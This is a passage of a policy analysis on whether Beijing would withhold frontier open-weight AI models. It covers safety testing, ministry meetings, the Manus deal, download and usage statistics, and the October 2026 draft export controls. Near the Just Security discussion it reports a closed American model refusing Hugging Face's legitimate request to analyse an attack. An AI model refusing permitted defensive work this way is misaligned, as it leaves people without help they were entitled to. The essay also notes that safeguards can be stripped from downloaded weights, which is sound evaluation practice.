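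Sheehan and Singer judge that China has further to go here than the United States, though they consider the science of measuring AI safety immature everywhere. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the Cyberspace Administration's data and technology support centre, said in September 2026 that China urgently needed to fill gaps in its routine testing for contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and of the strength of safeguards, according to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026).

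Better tests of safeguards would not settle which weights to withhold, because a criminal can remove safeguards from downloaded weights. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-affiliated research institute, assessed 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai. Most lacked safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. That finding is useful to a company that wants to build a product on one of these models, but a model that refuses every harmful request in the laboratory may still be dangerous to publish. Reviewers would need to remove the safeguards and then measure what the model can do, for instance by letting it attack a practice network.

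CAICT notes that Chinese evaluators concentrate on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign evaluators pay more attention to frontier risks and malicious intentions. This has started to change. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that TC260 has set up a working group on AI safety and that a major state-backed testing institution has added frontier risks to its benchmark. The shortage of good tests therefore looks like a reason for Beijing to move slowly, but it is unlikely to rule out tiers permanently.

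Thresholds are a harder problem because they go out of date. If officials require a review of every model above a certain size, engineers will learn to get the same abilities from smaller models, which escape review, while harmless models grow past the limit and fill the queue. Özcan and colleagues accept size as a rough guide to capability, though no longer a perfect one. They also found that some of the ten most downloaded open text models in mid-2025 were about 400 times larger than others. That range is a good reason to treat open models differently from one another, but it doesn't determine where the threshold should be.

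Officials could instead define the top tier by comparison with the best models in the world. They would not need to update such a threshold as models improved, but its effect on China would depend on how close Chinese models were to the best ones. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were 5 to 22 months behind the most advanced closed ones, depending on the task. A tier for models at the frontier would have covered few open models or none at that time. By the summer of 2026 the same rule could have covered the flagship models of several Chinese companies.

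The officials behind the safety frameworks know that their rules go out of date, and TC260 has issued a new version every September since 2024. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped to write version 3.0, told state media that evaluators adjust the content and scope of their tests as the technology develops. They combine companies' own assessments with third-party checks and spot checks by regulators, 央广网 reported. Updating tests in this way suits an online service, which a provider can retest and correct. But if officials set the threshold for open weights too high, lowering it later will not recall the models that companies have already published.

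Even with good tests, withholding a frontier tier would remove the releases that attract the most attention. Webster observes that American companies keep even their older models closed, while China appears to share its best with everyone. Chinese start-ups also saw from the response to DeepSeek how much an open release can help them find investors and recruits. Releasing many small models would hardly have the same effect as releasing K3. Moonshot could still have offered K3 through an API, but foreign customers would have had to trust a Chinese company's servers. Cheung and Wang report that Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.ai, told an interviewer in 2025 that in the American market "people just don't accept your API".

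Officials could reduce this drawback by delaying flagship models for a few months instead of withholding them permanently. During the delay, foreign developers might publish comparable weights, which would lower the marginal risk of the Chinese release. But those developers would also take much of the attention the Chinese company had hoped to get by publishing first.

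## The view that weights will be closed for advantage or profit, not safety

A Chinese company might keep its best model closed even if nobody thought it was dangerous. Officials might want to keep valuable technology from American competitors, or the company could expect to earn more by selling access than by giving the weights away. Observers who stress these motives also expect some models to be closed, but they would not take that as a sign that Beijing had become worried about safety. They can point to the government's recent efforts to keep AI technology and staff in China, and to models that companies have kept closed without any known government order.

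### The Ministry of Commerce's meetings

On 7 July 2026 Reuters reported that officials had met leading technology companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, over the previous month to discuss restricting foreign access to China's most advanced AI models. According to the version in The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), the Ministry of Commerce led the meetings, and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, also attended. Reuters relied on three unnamed people familiar with the talks, and none of the agencies or companies responded to its questions.

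Two of these people said the talks covered closed models as well as more open ones. One also described ideas for making any leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offence under the national security law and for restricting who may fund Chinese AI start-ups.

The investment idea has little to do with safety. It would affect who can own a start-up and learn its methods, but the public could still download whatever the start-up published. The idea about leaks is harder to classify, because stolen weights, like published ones, can't be recalled, so punishing leaks could serve safety. But Reuters described an offence that would cover proprietary AI technology in general, so stealing a cheap way to train models would presumably count as much as stealing a dangerous model.

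Officials had not settled the scope of the restrictions. Two sources said they might apply only to future models, and it was unclear whether or when they would take effect. Reuters could not find out how they would work.

Later that month, *China Considers Tighter Export Controls on AI and Semiconductor Technologies* (2026), an AI-generated summary on the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, said the aim was to stop the West from acquiring Chinese technology. It listed semiconductor technology and key training data alongside advanced models. If the summary is accurate, the list suggests that officials were thinking mainly about China's technological position, because chip-making technology, unlike an AI model, could not be used to attack a power station.

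### The Manus case

The Chinese government had already intervened to stop Meta from buying Butterfly Effect, a Chinese-founded start-up. Butterfly Effect developed Manus, an AI agent that carries out tasks such as market research and coding on its own. China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) reports that the start-up raised $75 million in May 2025 in a round led by Benchmark, then closed its offices in China, laid off employees and moved to Singapore. The move allowed it to get around American restrictions on investment in Chinese AI companies.

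Meta bought Manus in late December 2025 for more than $2 billion. The Chinese authorities began investigating shortly after the announcement (ChinaTechNews, *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal*, 2026), although Meta said the purchase "complied fully with applicable law". In April 2026 the NDRC ordered Meta to undo the purchase. By June, Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems and Manus's founders were trying to raise $1 billion to buy the company back (Stan, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*, 2026). In August Manus announced that it was becoming independent again.

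Officials gave national security as the reason for the order. China Money Network interprets it as an attempt to stop American companies from acquiring Chinese AI talent and intellectual property. That seems right, because the order changed who owned Manus without stopping foreigners from using its agent. Reuters' sources said officials were also investigating whether Manus and other AI start-ups that had moved abroad had broken export control laws. Bloomberg had reported in May that leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad, though Reuters could not verify this (Ghosh, 2026, *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*).

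But officials who blocked the Manus sale would not necessarily block the release of weights. Three months after the NDRC's order stopped Meta from keeping Manus, Meta could still download Kimi K3 for free. One explanation is that officials care most about the people and methods that will produce the next model, which a company doesn't get by downloading weights. If so, they have less reason to stop open releases than the Manus case suggests.

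The Strategist argues that it could make strategic sense for Chinese companies to withhold frontier weights if Chinese models overtook American ones. American companies gain relatively little from Chinese weights as long as their own models are better. In October 2026, Reuters still described Anthropic and OpenAI as being in the lead, in AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

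### What companies earn from closed and open models

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, keeps its flagship Doubao models closed. *字节豆包Seed2.1 正式发布* (杨, 2026) reports that when the company launched Doubao Seed 2.1 in June 2026, it offered the models in its own products and through an API on its cloud platform, Volcano Engine. ByteDance has so many users and so much hardware that it doesn't need outsiders to run its models. The Doubao app had passed 100 million daily users by December 2025, according to DoNews' *字节Seed*. ByteDance also has the money to serve them. *字节Seed首次分享大模型技术思考和路线* (邓 and 张, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that it was considering capital spending of $70 billion in 2026 and $100 billion in 2027.

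Danger is an unlikely explanation for ByteDance's choice. According to the headline of 杨's article, Seed 2.1 is level with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three abilities. The testing company Artificial Analysis considers Moonshot's K3 comparable to GPT-5.5, according to Reuters' *China's Moonshot in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing*. So Moonshot published a model roughly as strong as the one ByteDance kept closed.

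ByteDance does publish some research. In October 2025 its staff released Ouro, a model that runs text through the same layers repeatedly, which adds computation without adding weights. Almost a year later, reports said OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a similar design. OpenAI may have arrived at it independently, but an official worried about losing technology could see Ouro as a warning. Deng and Zhang instead present it as a success for ByteDance.

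Alibaba has changed its approach more than once. From January 2025 it offered its strongest line, Qwen Max, only through its API and chat app, while publishing the weights of many smaller models, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. It also kept the most powerful Qwen 3.6 model closed, and Webster thinks the most likely reason was business. Alibaba then closed Qwen3.5-Omni, although it had published that model's predecessor. Its cloud division cited the Omni series' relatively low popularity with developers, Digital Today reported.

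In April 2026, much of the Chinese industry also seemed to be moving to closed models. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* noted that Alibaba's new models, Z.ai's GLM-5-Turbo and the flagship models of Tencent and Baidu were all closed, and explained that the companies needed money. Gulf investors had put about $100 million into MiniMax and Z.ai, compared with about $15 billion into Anthropic and OpenAI. ChinaTalk did not expect the Chinese state to pay for open models either, and predicted that most future open releases would be somewhat less capable than the best Chinese models.

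That prediction had failed by August, after Moonshot published K3 and Alibaba published a version of Qwen3.8-Max. Webster describes Alibaba as returning to open Max weights, but the Qwen team says on the model's page that this was the first open Max-class model. ChinaTalk was still right about the need for money, but it didn't foresee that companies would find a way to charge for models they had published.

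Moonshot and Alibaba used their licences to restrict commercial use of their models. Under Moonshot's licence for K3, any business with more than $20 million in annual revenue must reach an agreement with Moonshot before it sells access to the model. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* calls this threshold "comically low", because almost every cloud platform that sells access to models exceeds it. Alibaba set its threshold at $50 million and applied it to businesses that offer AI work assistants as well as those that sell access to the model, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* (2026). Companies may use either model internally without a separate agreement. Alibaba also kept some features, including image input and built-in tools, for its paid version.

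In late August, Reuters reported that Moonshot was asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of the revenue from K3 on their clouds. The talks were early, and the companies had not agreed on how to divide the revenue or audit usage. Alibaba was seeking similar deals with major users of its own model.

A start-up may have more reason than a cloud company to accept such an arrangement. If a customer runs Qwen on Amazon's servers, Alibaba loses the chance to sell that customer computing power, and probably other cloud services too. Even 30% of Amazon's revenue from the model might not make up for this. Moonshot has much less computing power to sell. Within 48 hours of K3's launch, demand was straining its capacity and it suspended new subscriptions, according to The Standard's *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3*. Moonshot could earn a share of the revenue if customers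 it turns away use K3 on Amazon.

Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed, and it was received so poorly that the company decided to release the weights of later ones, according to Interconnected. Even so, technicians at Moonshot told The Strategist in May 2026 that the marketing team preferred closed models because they bring in more revenue, while the research team favoured open ones. If Moonshot acquires far more chips, perhaps with money from its planned stock market listing, the marketing team's argument will get stronger.

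Alibaba had commercial reasons to open Qwen3.8-Max despite its cloud business. Lv (2026), in *Alibaba Will Make Max AI Model Open Source for First Time*, explains that other Chinese companies had won market share with cheap open models, and that Alibaba wanted more influence over the AI agents people will build. Commercial pressure can thus lead a company to open a model as well as close one, and Alibaba's policy on its best models changed within a few months. A Chinese company's decision to keep a single flagship closed is therefore weak evidence about Beijing. The ministry's meetings also did not stop Alibaba, which took part in them and published its first Max weights soon afterwards.

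### Whether the motives can be told apart

Officials rarely explain a restriction fully, but its design should reflect what they want it to achieve. The table shows what to expect if each motive were the only one.

| | To prevent harm | To protect technology | To earn revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who decides** | Government or company | Government | Company |
| **Who cannot get the weights** | Anyone without approval, in China or abroad | Foreigners | Anyone who might otherwise pay |
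| **Which models stay closed** | Those with dangerous capabilities | Those ahead of foreign competitors | Those the company can sell itself |
| **Which models stay open** | Weaker ones, even if their design is new | Ones that competitors can already match | Ones that attract customers |
| **What would end the restriction** | Better defences against misuse | Loss of the technological lead | A more profitable way to publish |

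By these criteria, the ideas Reuters reported in July seem mostly meant to protect technology. The officials discussed foreign access, the most advanced models, theft and investors, and Reuters did not mention any test for dangerous capabilities. The October draft export controls are more mixed, since the ministry gave preventing misuse as one of its reasons.

The criteria are less reliable for the strongest models, which tend to be both the most valuable and the most dangerous. A rule based on competitive rank and one based on hacking ability would often cover the same coding model. Observers would learn more about officials' motives from how they treated a mediocre general model, trained by a Chinese company, that was exceptionally good at writing malware. Officials who only wanted to protect China's technological lead would have little reason to withhold it.

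A rule that applies only to exports may also be hard to recognize, because limiting weights to users in China would still mean ending public downloads. If any Chinese bank or university could get a private copy afterward without a safety review, officials were probably protecting technology.

The criteria can mislead, as they do in a recent American case. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone. *Beijing Grapples with Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute, attributes the controls to the models' hacking capabilities, although a rule that applies only to foreigners looks like technology protection. The government lifted the controls on Fable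 after new safeguards were in place. The condition for lifting a restriction may therefore be better evidence of its purpose than the nationality of the people it affects.

### Fear of Mythos

The main objection to distinguishing safety from advantage or profit is that Beijing does not separate these aims. Officials who want both development and security could withhold a model because it is both dangerous and valuable, without deciding which reason matters more.

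Reuters' report contains some support for this. Two of its sources said Chinese authorities were deeply worried about Mythos and feared Washington might use it against Chinese interests. FDD concludes that the meetings reflected growing concern about the cyber capabilities of China's own models. Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) is more cautious, suggesting that Beijing wants the kind of control Washington has over the release of dangerous tools.

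FDD's conclusion goes further than the evidence. Reuters described fear of Mythos, an American model under American control, and withholding Kimi or Qwen would not make China any safer from it. That fear could also strengthen the competitive motive. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the cybersecurity company 360, has said that China needs to develop its own Mythos, and officials who agreed might want to keep such a model as a national asset.

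Trivium's interpretation is more plausible, because officials who have seen what Mythos can do would have reason to worry about who might get a Chinese equivalent. If the Chinese model only matched what American companies already had, withholding its weights would deprive the United States of very little and would mainly affect criminals and governments without a comparable model. A government order to keep the weights closed would then be fairly good evidence of a safety motive, even if the ministry justified it as protecting Chinese technology.

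## What China gains from the worldwide use of its models

If Beijing stopped a release for safety reasons, China would lose part of whatever it gains from foreign use of its models. Foreign use is large and has grown quickly, but it is much harder to tell whether that use has brought China goodwill, sales or influence over technical rules.

### Downloads

Hugging Face counted about 2.045 billion downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models in the first seven months of 2026, compared with 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's. The figures are from the platform's August report, as cited in *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), a China Daily article on the website of CCPIT, a Chinese trade-promotion body.

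Alibaba itself claims more than 3 billion downloads of its models. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) dates these downloads to the past six months, but CCPIT describes them as a cumulative total from all platforms, including China's ModelScope. CCPIT's description seems more reliable because it explains why Alibaba's number is higher than Hugging Face's.

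*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) uses a stricter method and gives a much lower count of 942 million Qwen downloads between November 2023 and March 2026. It tracks about 1,500 language models and filters suspicious spikes out of the older data. It also excludes embedding models, which convert text into numbers so that software can search and compare it. People download these models in enormous quantities.

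Download counts don't show how many people use a model. Lambert and Brand explain that Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files, so if a company's software fetches a fresh copy for each automatic test, each copy is counted. AI World notes that people can also download a model repeatedly just to raise its count. Downloads can also understate use, because a company that downloads Qwen once and then serves a million customers from its own computers counts as a single download.

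China's share of model downloads depends heavily on which downloads are counted. Meinhardt and colleagues attribute 17.1% of all Hugging Face downloads between August 2024 and August 2025 to Chinese developers and 15.8% to American developers. In its spring report, Hugging Face (2026) put China's share over the past year at 41%, a widely cited figure. In Lambert and Brand's data, Chinese models account for 56% of all downloads up to March 2026.

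The different periods explain some of this, but probably not all. Hugging Face also reported that about half of all downloads are of models whose makers have no clear home country. If China's 41% were a share of all downloads, less than a tenth would be left for the United States, Europe and the rest of the world together, so the figure probably excludes many models. The sources do agree that China has overtaken the United States.

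Most of this traffic is in small models. Those with under a billion weights account for 83% of all-time downloads where the size is known, according to theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026*. Qwen's total for early 2026 was also about 55 times Moonshot's, which works out at roughly 37 million downloads for all the Kimi models. Lambert and Brand put DeepSeek's cumulative total at 128 million in January 2026. Their count of individual models on 23 May 2026 shows how far the Chinese flagships were behind one small Qwen model that handles text and images:

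| Model | Developer | Number of weights | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct** | Alibaba | 2 billion | 206.8 million |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | DeepSeek | 671 billion | 24.8 million |
| **Kimi-K2.5** | Moonshot AI | Over 250 billion | 11.7 million |
| **GLM-5-FP8** | Z.ai | Over 250 billion | 7.9 million |
| **Qwen3.5-397B-A17B** | Alibaba | 397 billion | 3.8 million |

### Derivatives and hosted use

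By the end of November 2026, developers had built more than 170,000 models on top of Qwen, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026). In August the number on Hugging Face was 151,448. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's finding that developers added 180 to 210 derivatives a day in the first seven months of the year, a rate consistent with the November figure. Alibaba's own count is more than 300,000.

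A derivative may be a version that someone has carefully retrained for a new language, or just a compressed copy that fits on a laptop. Either is easy to make, and many attract almost no users. According to theCUBE Research, 85.6% of all models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads. Lambert and Brand therefore count only derivatives with more than five downloads and exclude copies that people have merely repackaged to run on their own computers. Even by this count, Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. This is better evidence of influence than downloads, because a developer had to choose Qwen as the starting point.

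Many people pay a company to run open models for them instead of downloading the models. The best-known figures on this use come from OpenRouter, which passes developers' requests on to many models. 龙 reports in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国* that OpenRouter's six most popular models in July 2026 all came from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Z.ai, and that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 came seventh. In a passage about AI agents, 凤凰网 reported that the latest DeepSeek and GLM models together received about a fifth of the relevant requests on OpenRouter in the autumn.

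In January 2026, Chinese models processed 72.7% of the tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes) handled by the ten most-used open models on OpenRouter, according to Lambert and Brand. DeepSeek alone processed 31.1%. These shares exclude ChatGPT and other closed services.

OpenRouter covers only one part of the market. Its customers are developers who can switch models easily, so cheap models probably do better there than elsewhere. Its data exclude, for example, a bank that contracts directly with OpenAI or a ministry that runs Qwen on its own server. *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* (Yaqiu Wang, 2026) repeats a Chinese newspaper's claim that Chinese models accounted for over half of "global token use" in February 2026. The claim comes with no explanation of how the share was measured, and it more likely describes a platform such as OpenRouter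 than the whole world.

### Who builds on Chinese models

Singapore is the clearest case of a government choosing a Chinese model. In 2025 its national AI programme decided to build its flagship language model on Alibaba's Qwen3, although Singapore can afford American services. Meinhardt and colleagues suggest that the decision may bring business from across Southeast Asia to Alibaba's cloud platform, but they give no sales figures.

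In Uganda, developers built a local-language chatbot by retraining Qwen-3. Meinhardt and colleagues also report that Huawei has marketed DeepSeek's models as part of its cloud services in South Africa and other parts of sub-Saharan Africa. The models help Huawei sell those services, and the customer then depends on Huawei's computers even though the weights are free. Wang describes Chinese telecommunications projects abroad as a ready-made base for such deals, because they already include data centres and 5G networks.

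Cheung and Wang say Chinese models are being adopted quickly across Africa and Latin America, but they give no usage figures for either region and no example from Latin America. Download counts can't supply those figures because they record who made a model, not who uses it.

The evidence of commercial use is stronger in the United States. In *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*, Nolan (2026) reported in August that companies were starting to look beyond American suppliers. Price is a large part of the attraction. According to 凤凰网, GLM-5.3 solved 69% of tasks on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, at an average cost of $3.99 each, while Anthropic's Fable 5 solved 70% at $13.41.

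American developers also build on Chinese models. Most of the open models with over 100 billion parameters that American organisations published in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*. Some were trained further, but others were only compressed or converted to run on particular hardware, so the majority does not mean that American companies had stopped training their own models.

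Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* describes how Hugging Face used a Chinese model to investigate a break-in by an OpenAI model. The company first tried a closed American model, which refused because its safeguards treated the questions as a request to hack. Hugging Face then ran GLM 5.2 on its own computers to analyse the attack.

### "Using technology to carry rules"

Some people in China hope that foreign use of Chinese models will bring influence as well as customers. Zhang Huibin, the law professor who wants the state to treat open weights as infrastructure, argues that countries that receive strong open models as a "digital public good" will also accept Chinese technical standards and governance norms. Zhang calls this "using technology to carry rules" (以技术带规则, quoted in Cheung and Wang) and considers it more persuasive than exporting rules alone.

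Using Chinese models would presumably lead countries to adopt Chinese standards through habit and convenience. Engineers in a developing country build a public service on Qwen because it is free and good enough. They learn to work with it, and their next project has to be compatible with the first. When their government needs safety tests or technical standards, Chinese ones already suit its systems, and adopting them is cheaper than writing its own.

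Beijing can also spread such standards through a new institution, the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries signed up to as founding members in July 2026. Its stated aim is to close the "intelligence gap" facing developing countries. Cheung and Wang compare it with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which Beijing set up more than a decade ago to lend money for development. They think access to models now plays the role that loans played then.

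The comparison also points to a weakness in the strategy. A bank can lend to one government and refuse another, but anyone can download Qwen, whether or not their country has joined the organisation. Cheung and Wang say China has already handed over the benefits. The organisation therefore has to attract members with something else, such as training, computing power or help with adapting models. If Beijing stopped public downloads and gave its best weights only to friendly governments, it would have more to bargain with. So if it wanted influence above all, it might have a reason other than safety to restrict weights.

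### What foreign use has changed so far

There is little sign yet that Chinese technical standards have spread with the models. Cheung and Wang, writing a month after the organisation was founded in Shanghai, cite no standard that it had produced. People who adapt and run open models mostly use software that did not come from Chinese AI companies. theCUBE Research points to the rapid growth of GGUF, a file format for running compressed models on ordinary computers. It also warns that users of open models can become dependent on particular clouds, chips and software, but that dependence could benefit Nvidia as easily as Huawei.

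Nvidia's position looks secure so far. 凤凰网 reported that Nvidia's chips trained 41.6% of the top models on Hugging Face, and that about half of the top models come with no information about their training chips. Nvidia's share was slightly higher than in June, despite the popularity of Chinese models. Open weights may help Huawei improve its software, but they have not yet obviously drawn the leading developers away from American hardware.

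China's content rules have spread further. AI service providers in China must uphold "core socialist values", and developers train their models accordingly. Retraining a model for another country does not necessarily remove the effects of this training. A China Media Project study cited by Wang found that the Ugandan chatbot repeated Beijing's preferred account of China and softened criticism of Uganda's own government. Some foreign companies that adopted a DeepSeek model tried to remove its pro-Beijing bias, not always successfully, and others did not try.

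This is the best evidence for Zhang's mechanism, though it shows the spread of a set of answers rather than of a standard that Ugandan officials had considered and accepted. The effect could backfire, because a government that discovers foreign propaganda in a public service may want to replace the model. Still, Beijing probably values it, and it depends less on the strongest models than on cheap ones that many people can adapt.

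The evidence that open weights lead to cloud purchases is plausible but anecdotal. Alibaba sells Qwen to businesses in Southeast Asia and Africa through its cloud platform, which Rai describes as an advantage that many of its rivals lack. Showing how much of that business the open weights brought in would require figures on Alibaba's foreign cloud revenue before and after customers adopted Qwen.

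Diplomatic support is harder still to trace to AI. In the China–Africa action plan for 2025–2027, which also covers AI, African governments affirm the one-China principle and promise "firm support to China on issues relating to its core interests". Wang lists the plan among the agreements that advance Beijing's ideas about AI governance. But China has lent to and traded with these countries for decades, and nobody in this literature compares governments' votes before and after their countries adopted Chinese models. The 29 founding members of the organisation in Shanghai may have joined because of Chinese models, or because they already had close ties with China.

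State media treat the download figures as sufficient proof of China's gains. In *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot*, Zhang Weilan (2026) wrote in Global Times that Chinese models were becoming "indispensable tools" for more and more developers abroad. But people can depend on a tool without feeling warmth towards the country that made it, as American users do.

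### The American reaction

After Moonshot released Kimi K3, American officials accused it of stealing from Anthropic by training the model on Fable 5's answers, a practice called distillation. Moonshot denied this, and Nathan Lambert, co-author of *The ATOM Report*, argued that the timing made distillation from Fable 5 unlikely. Officials still suggested several ways to limit Chinese models. Just Security lists a ban on their use in government systems, disclosure requirements, warnings from regulators and intelligence agencies, and a national emergency declaration to restrict commercial transactions.

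A group of 179 AI companies, which OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon later joined, sent a letter urging the US administration not to restrict Chinese open-weight models. This is probably the clearest political benefit China has had from foreign use of its models, which gave influential American businesses a reason to oppose their own government's plans. But Just Security notes that the letter was less about China than about keeping open models available. The companies were defending their own interests, and many might switch quickly if an American developer offered equally good weights at the same price.

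Anthropic did not sign. It opposes a blanket ban on open weights but wants policies to stop companies in authoritarian states from distilling American models. Washington has also announced a "Tech Corps" of volunteers to promote American AI abroad. Wang links the programme to the growing use of Chinese open models in developing countries. It is evidence that American officials fear China's influence, but not of how much influence China has gained.

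The most impressive releases have drawbacks as well as benefits for Beijing. Moonshot's K3 won users in the United States, but within days it also set off the strongest calls yet to keep Chinese models out. If Washington excluded them, China would lose much of the benefit it gets from American use whatever it decided about open weights, so it would give up less by withholding a dangerous model. A ban would be hard to enforce on people who run the weights privately, but large companies and cloud platforms would have to obey it.

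### If only the strongest models stayed closed

Advocates of tiered governance assume that Beijing could withhold a few models and keep most of these gains, but how true this is depends on the gain.

Downloads would hardly change if companies had to withhold their flagship models. Models with over 70 billion weights accounted for only 3% of downloads in 2026, and no model published that year was among the 25 most downloaded, according to theCUBE Research. A company could also pass on some of a withheld flagship's abilities by training smaller models on its answers and releasing those, provided they did not inherit the dangerous ability. DeepSeek released smaller models trained this way in 2025, along with R1, the large model that supplied the answers.

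Hosted use would fall much more, because it is concentrated in large, recent models. Lambert and Brand found that Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, which has 309 billion weights, went from nothing to 27.2% of the tokens in their OpenRouter data by January 2026, the month after its release. Meta's share fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero that August, as developers moved to Chinese models. A Chinese company that closed its flagship model would lose the customers who use it through foreign cloud companies and do not trust Chinese servers.

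Under a restriction, China would also lose the attention that flagship launches attract. The models that get this attention are mostly not the ones people build on, which are smaller and older. Of the 25 models with the most downloads in 2026 and the 25 with the most "likes" from Hugging Face users, theCUBE Research found only one on both lists.

In the long run, developers might also abandon a family of models that no longer included the best ones. Llama's share of new derivatives fell from 44% in August 2024 to 11% in February 2026, according to Lambert and Brand. But Llama declined because its newer releases were less popular than Qwen's, not because Meta withheld a strong flagship while still publishing excellent small models. A narrow restriction of that kind would probably hurt China less than Llama's decline suggests.

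If Beijing restricted releases, competitors would be ready to fill the gap. In autumn 2026, Inkling-2-Mini from the American company Thinking Machines gained likes faster than any Western model before it, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning reached 2.44 million downloads, 凤凰网 reported. Both are still far behind the leading Qwen models. How much ground China lost would depend on whether Beijing held back one release for a few months or every flagship for years.

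A narrow restriction would probably affect developing countries least. Few users there could afford to run a model the size of K3, and Meinhardt and colleagues expect users with limited resources to value affordable, dependable access more than the best performance. Small and medium-sized Qwen models would still meet most of that need. But some governments might resent being offered less capable models, especially as Xi has criticised other countries for obstructing the development of AI elsewhere.

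## What the October 2026 draft export controls do to model weights

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls that are the closest Beijing has come to restricting only the strongest models. Their Announcement No. 48 lists 40 technologies that companies could no longer export freely, 23 of them in AI. The list includes the weights of the largest and highest-ranked models. Companies could still publish these weights under a simplified licence, and observers disagree about whether this protects open release or gives Beijing a way to stop it.

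### A draft list and a duty already in force

The announcement proposes a revision of the export catalogue, on which the public could comment until 15 November. It also requires companies to register exports of the listed technologies while the revision is pending, an order that took effect on the day of publication.

The commerce ministry has revised the catalogue repeatedly since 2001. The new draft would add 14 technologies to the prohibited part and 26 to the restricted part, across AI, biomedicine and solar power. The ministries planned to announce a final version after the consultation, according to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026). The new licence requirements do not apply until a revised catalogue takes effect, and the ministries can still change the thresholds before then.

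The registration duty applies in the meantime. Before exporting a listed technology, a company must register it in the commerce ministry's online system for technology trade. The company decides for itself whether its technology is on the list. The duty also covers exports already under way, as Leonhard Xu of the Berlin consultancy Sinolytics stressed, according to China Money Network. In *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), published by the state broadcaster 央视新闻, the ministry's spokesperson named three events that require registration: a transfer of ownership to a foreign party, a licence to use Chinese technology abroad, and a change that puts the owner under foreign control. The ministry can add others.

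The rule on foreign control would probably have applied to Meta's purchase of Manus if Manus had owned a listed technology. The purchase could have given Meta control of the technology without any files crossing the border. Ting Peng, a trade lawyer at BZW Law Firm, said the requirement goes beyond traditional technology transfers and could affect investments and corporate deals, China Money Network reported.

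The three events do not explicitly include publishing weights, but releasing an open-weight model seems to fit the second because its licence lets people abroad use it. DeepSeek and the start-up MiniMax evidently read the duty this way, since both registered open releases within a week of the announcement.

ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) calls the result an "approval", but companies would have to register, not obtain permission. The spokesperson said the purpose of registration was to learn what companies want to export, improve management and guard against potential risks. Even without a right of refusal, the ministry would gain a legal right to know about such an export beforehand, which it lacked when Moonshot published Kimi K3 in July. This would give officials time to call the company if they dislike a planned release.

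### What companies could not export at all

The draft's export bans cover little that a company would normally publish. One applies to technology for using AI to generate malicious code and vary it, which can help the code evade detection. Global Times reports that the bans also cover AI agents that serve critical national infrastructure, defence or core government work, and the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data.

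The rule on sensitive data would matter most for private versions of open models. If a ministry retrained a DeepSeek model on classified files, for example, the original weights would stay public, but the ministry's technical partner could not send the retrained version abroad. The rule presumably would not cover a general model trained on web pages, books and code, unless officials interpreted "key sensitive data" very broadly.

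The malicious-code item could be wider, since a strong general coding model can write malware if somebody removes its safeguards. The ministries apparently have specialised technology in mind, because they put a related item, AI-assisted discovery of vulnerabilities, in the restricted part. If every model that could write malware were prohibited, there would be little point in offering licences for the most capable ones. The boundary between prohibited and restricted technology is still important, because a company can get a licence only for restricted technology.

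Zhao Qiuyan, a researcher at an industry website, told Global Times that the draft prohibits exports of "core" large models and restricts exports of "important" ones. These tiers resemble those Chinese scholars had proposed, but the draft classifies a model as "core" based on its data or users, so the best general model in China could still be only "important".

### Three tests for restricted weights

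The draft would restrict a large model's weights if the model meets any one of three tests: it was trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP (single arithmetic operations), it has at least 2 trillion parameters (weights), or it ranks among the top ten models in the world. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) highlights the ranking test in its headline. Size is the simplest test for the largest Chinese models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so it would qualify however little computing Moonshot used to train it.

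The computing test is much harder to meet. Engineers estimate the computing used in training with a simple formula:

**Training FLOP ≈ 6 × active weights × training tokens**

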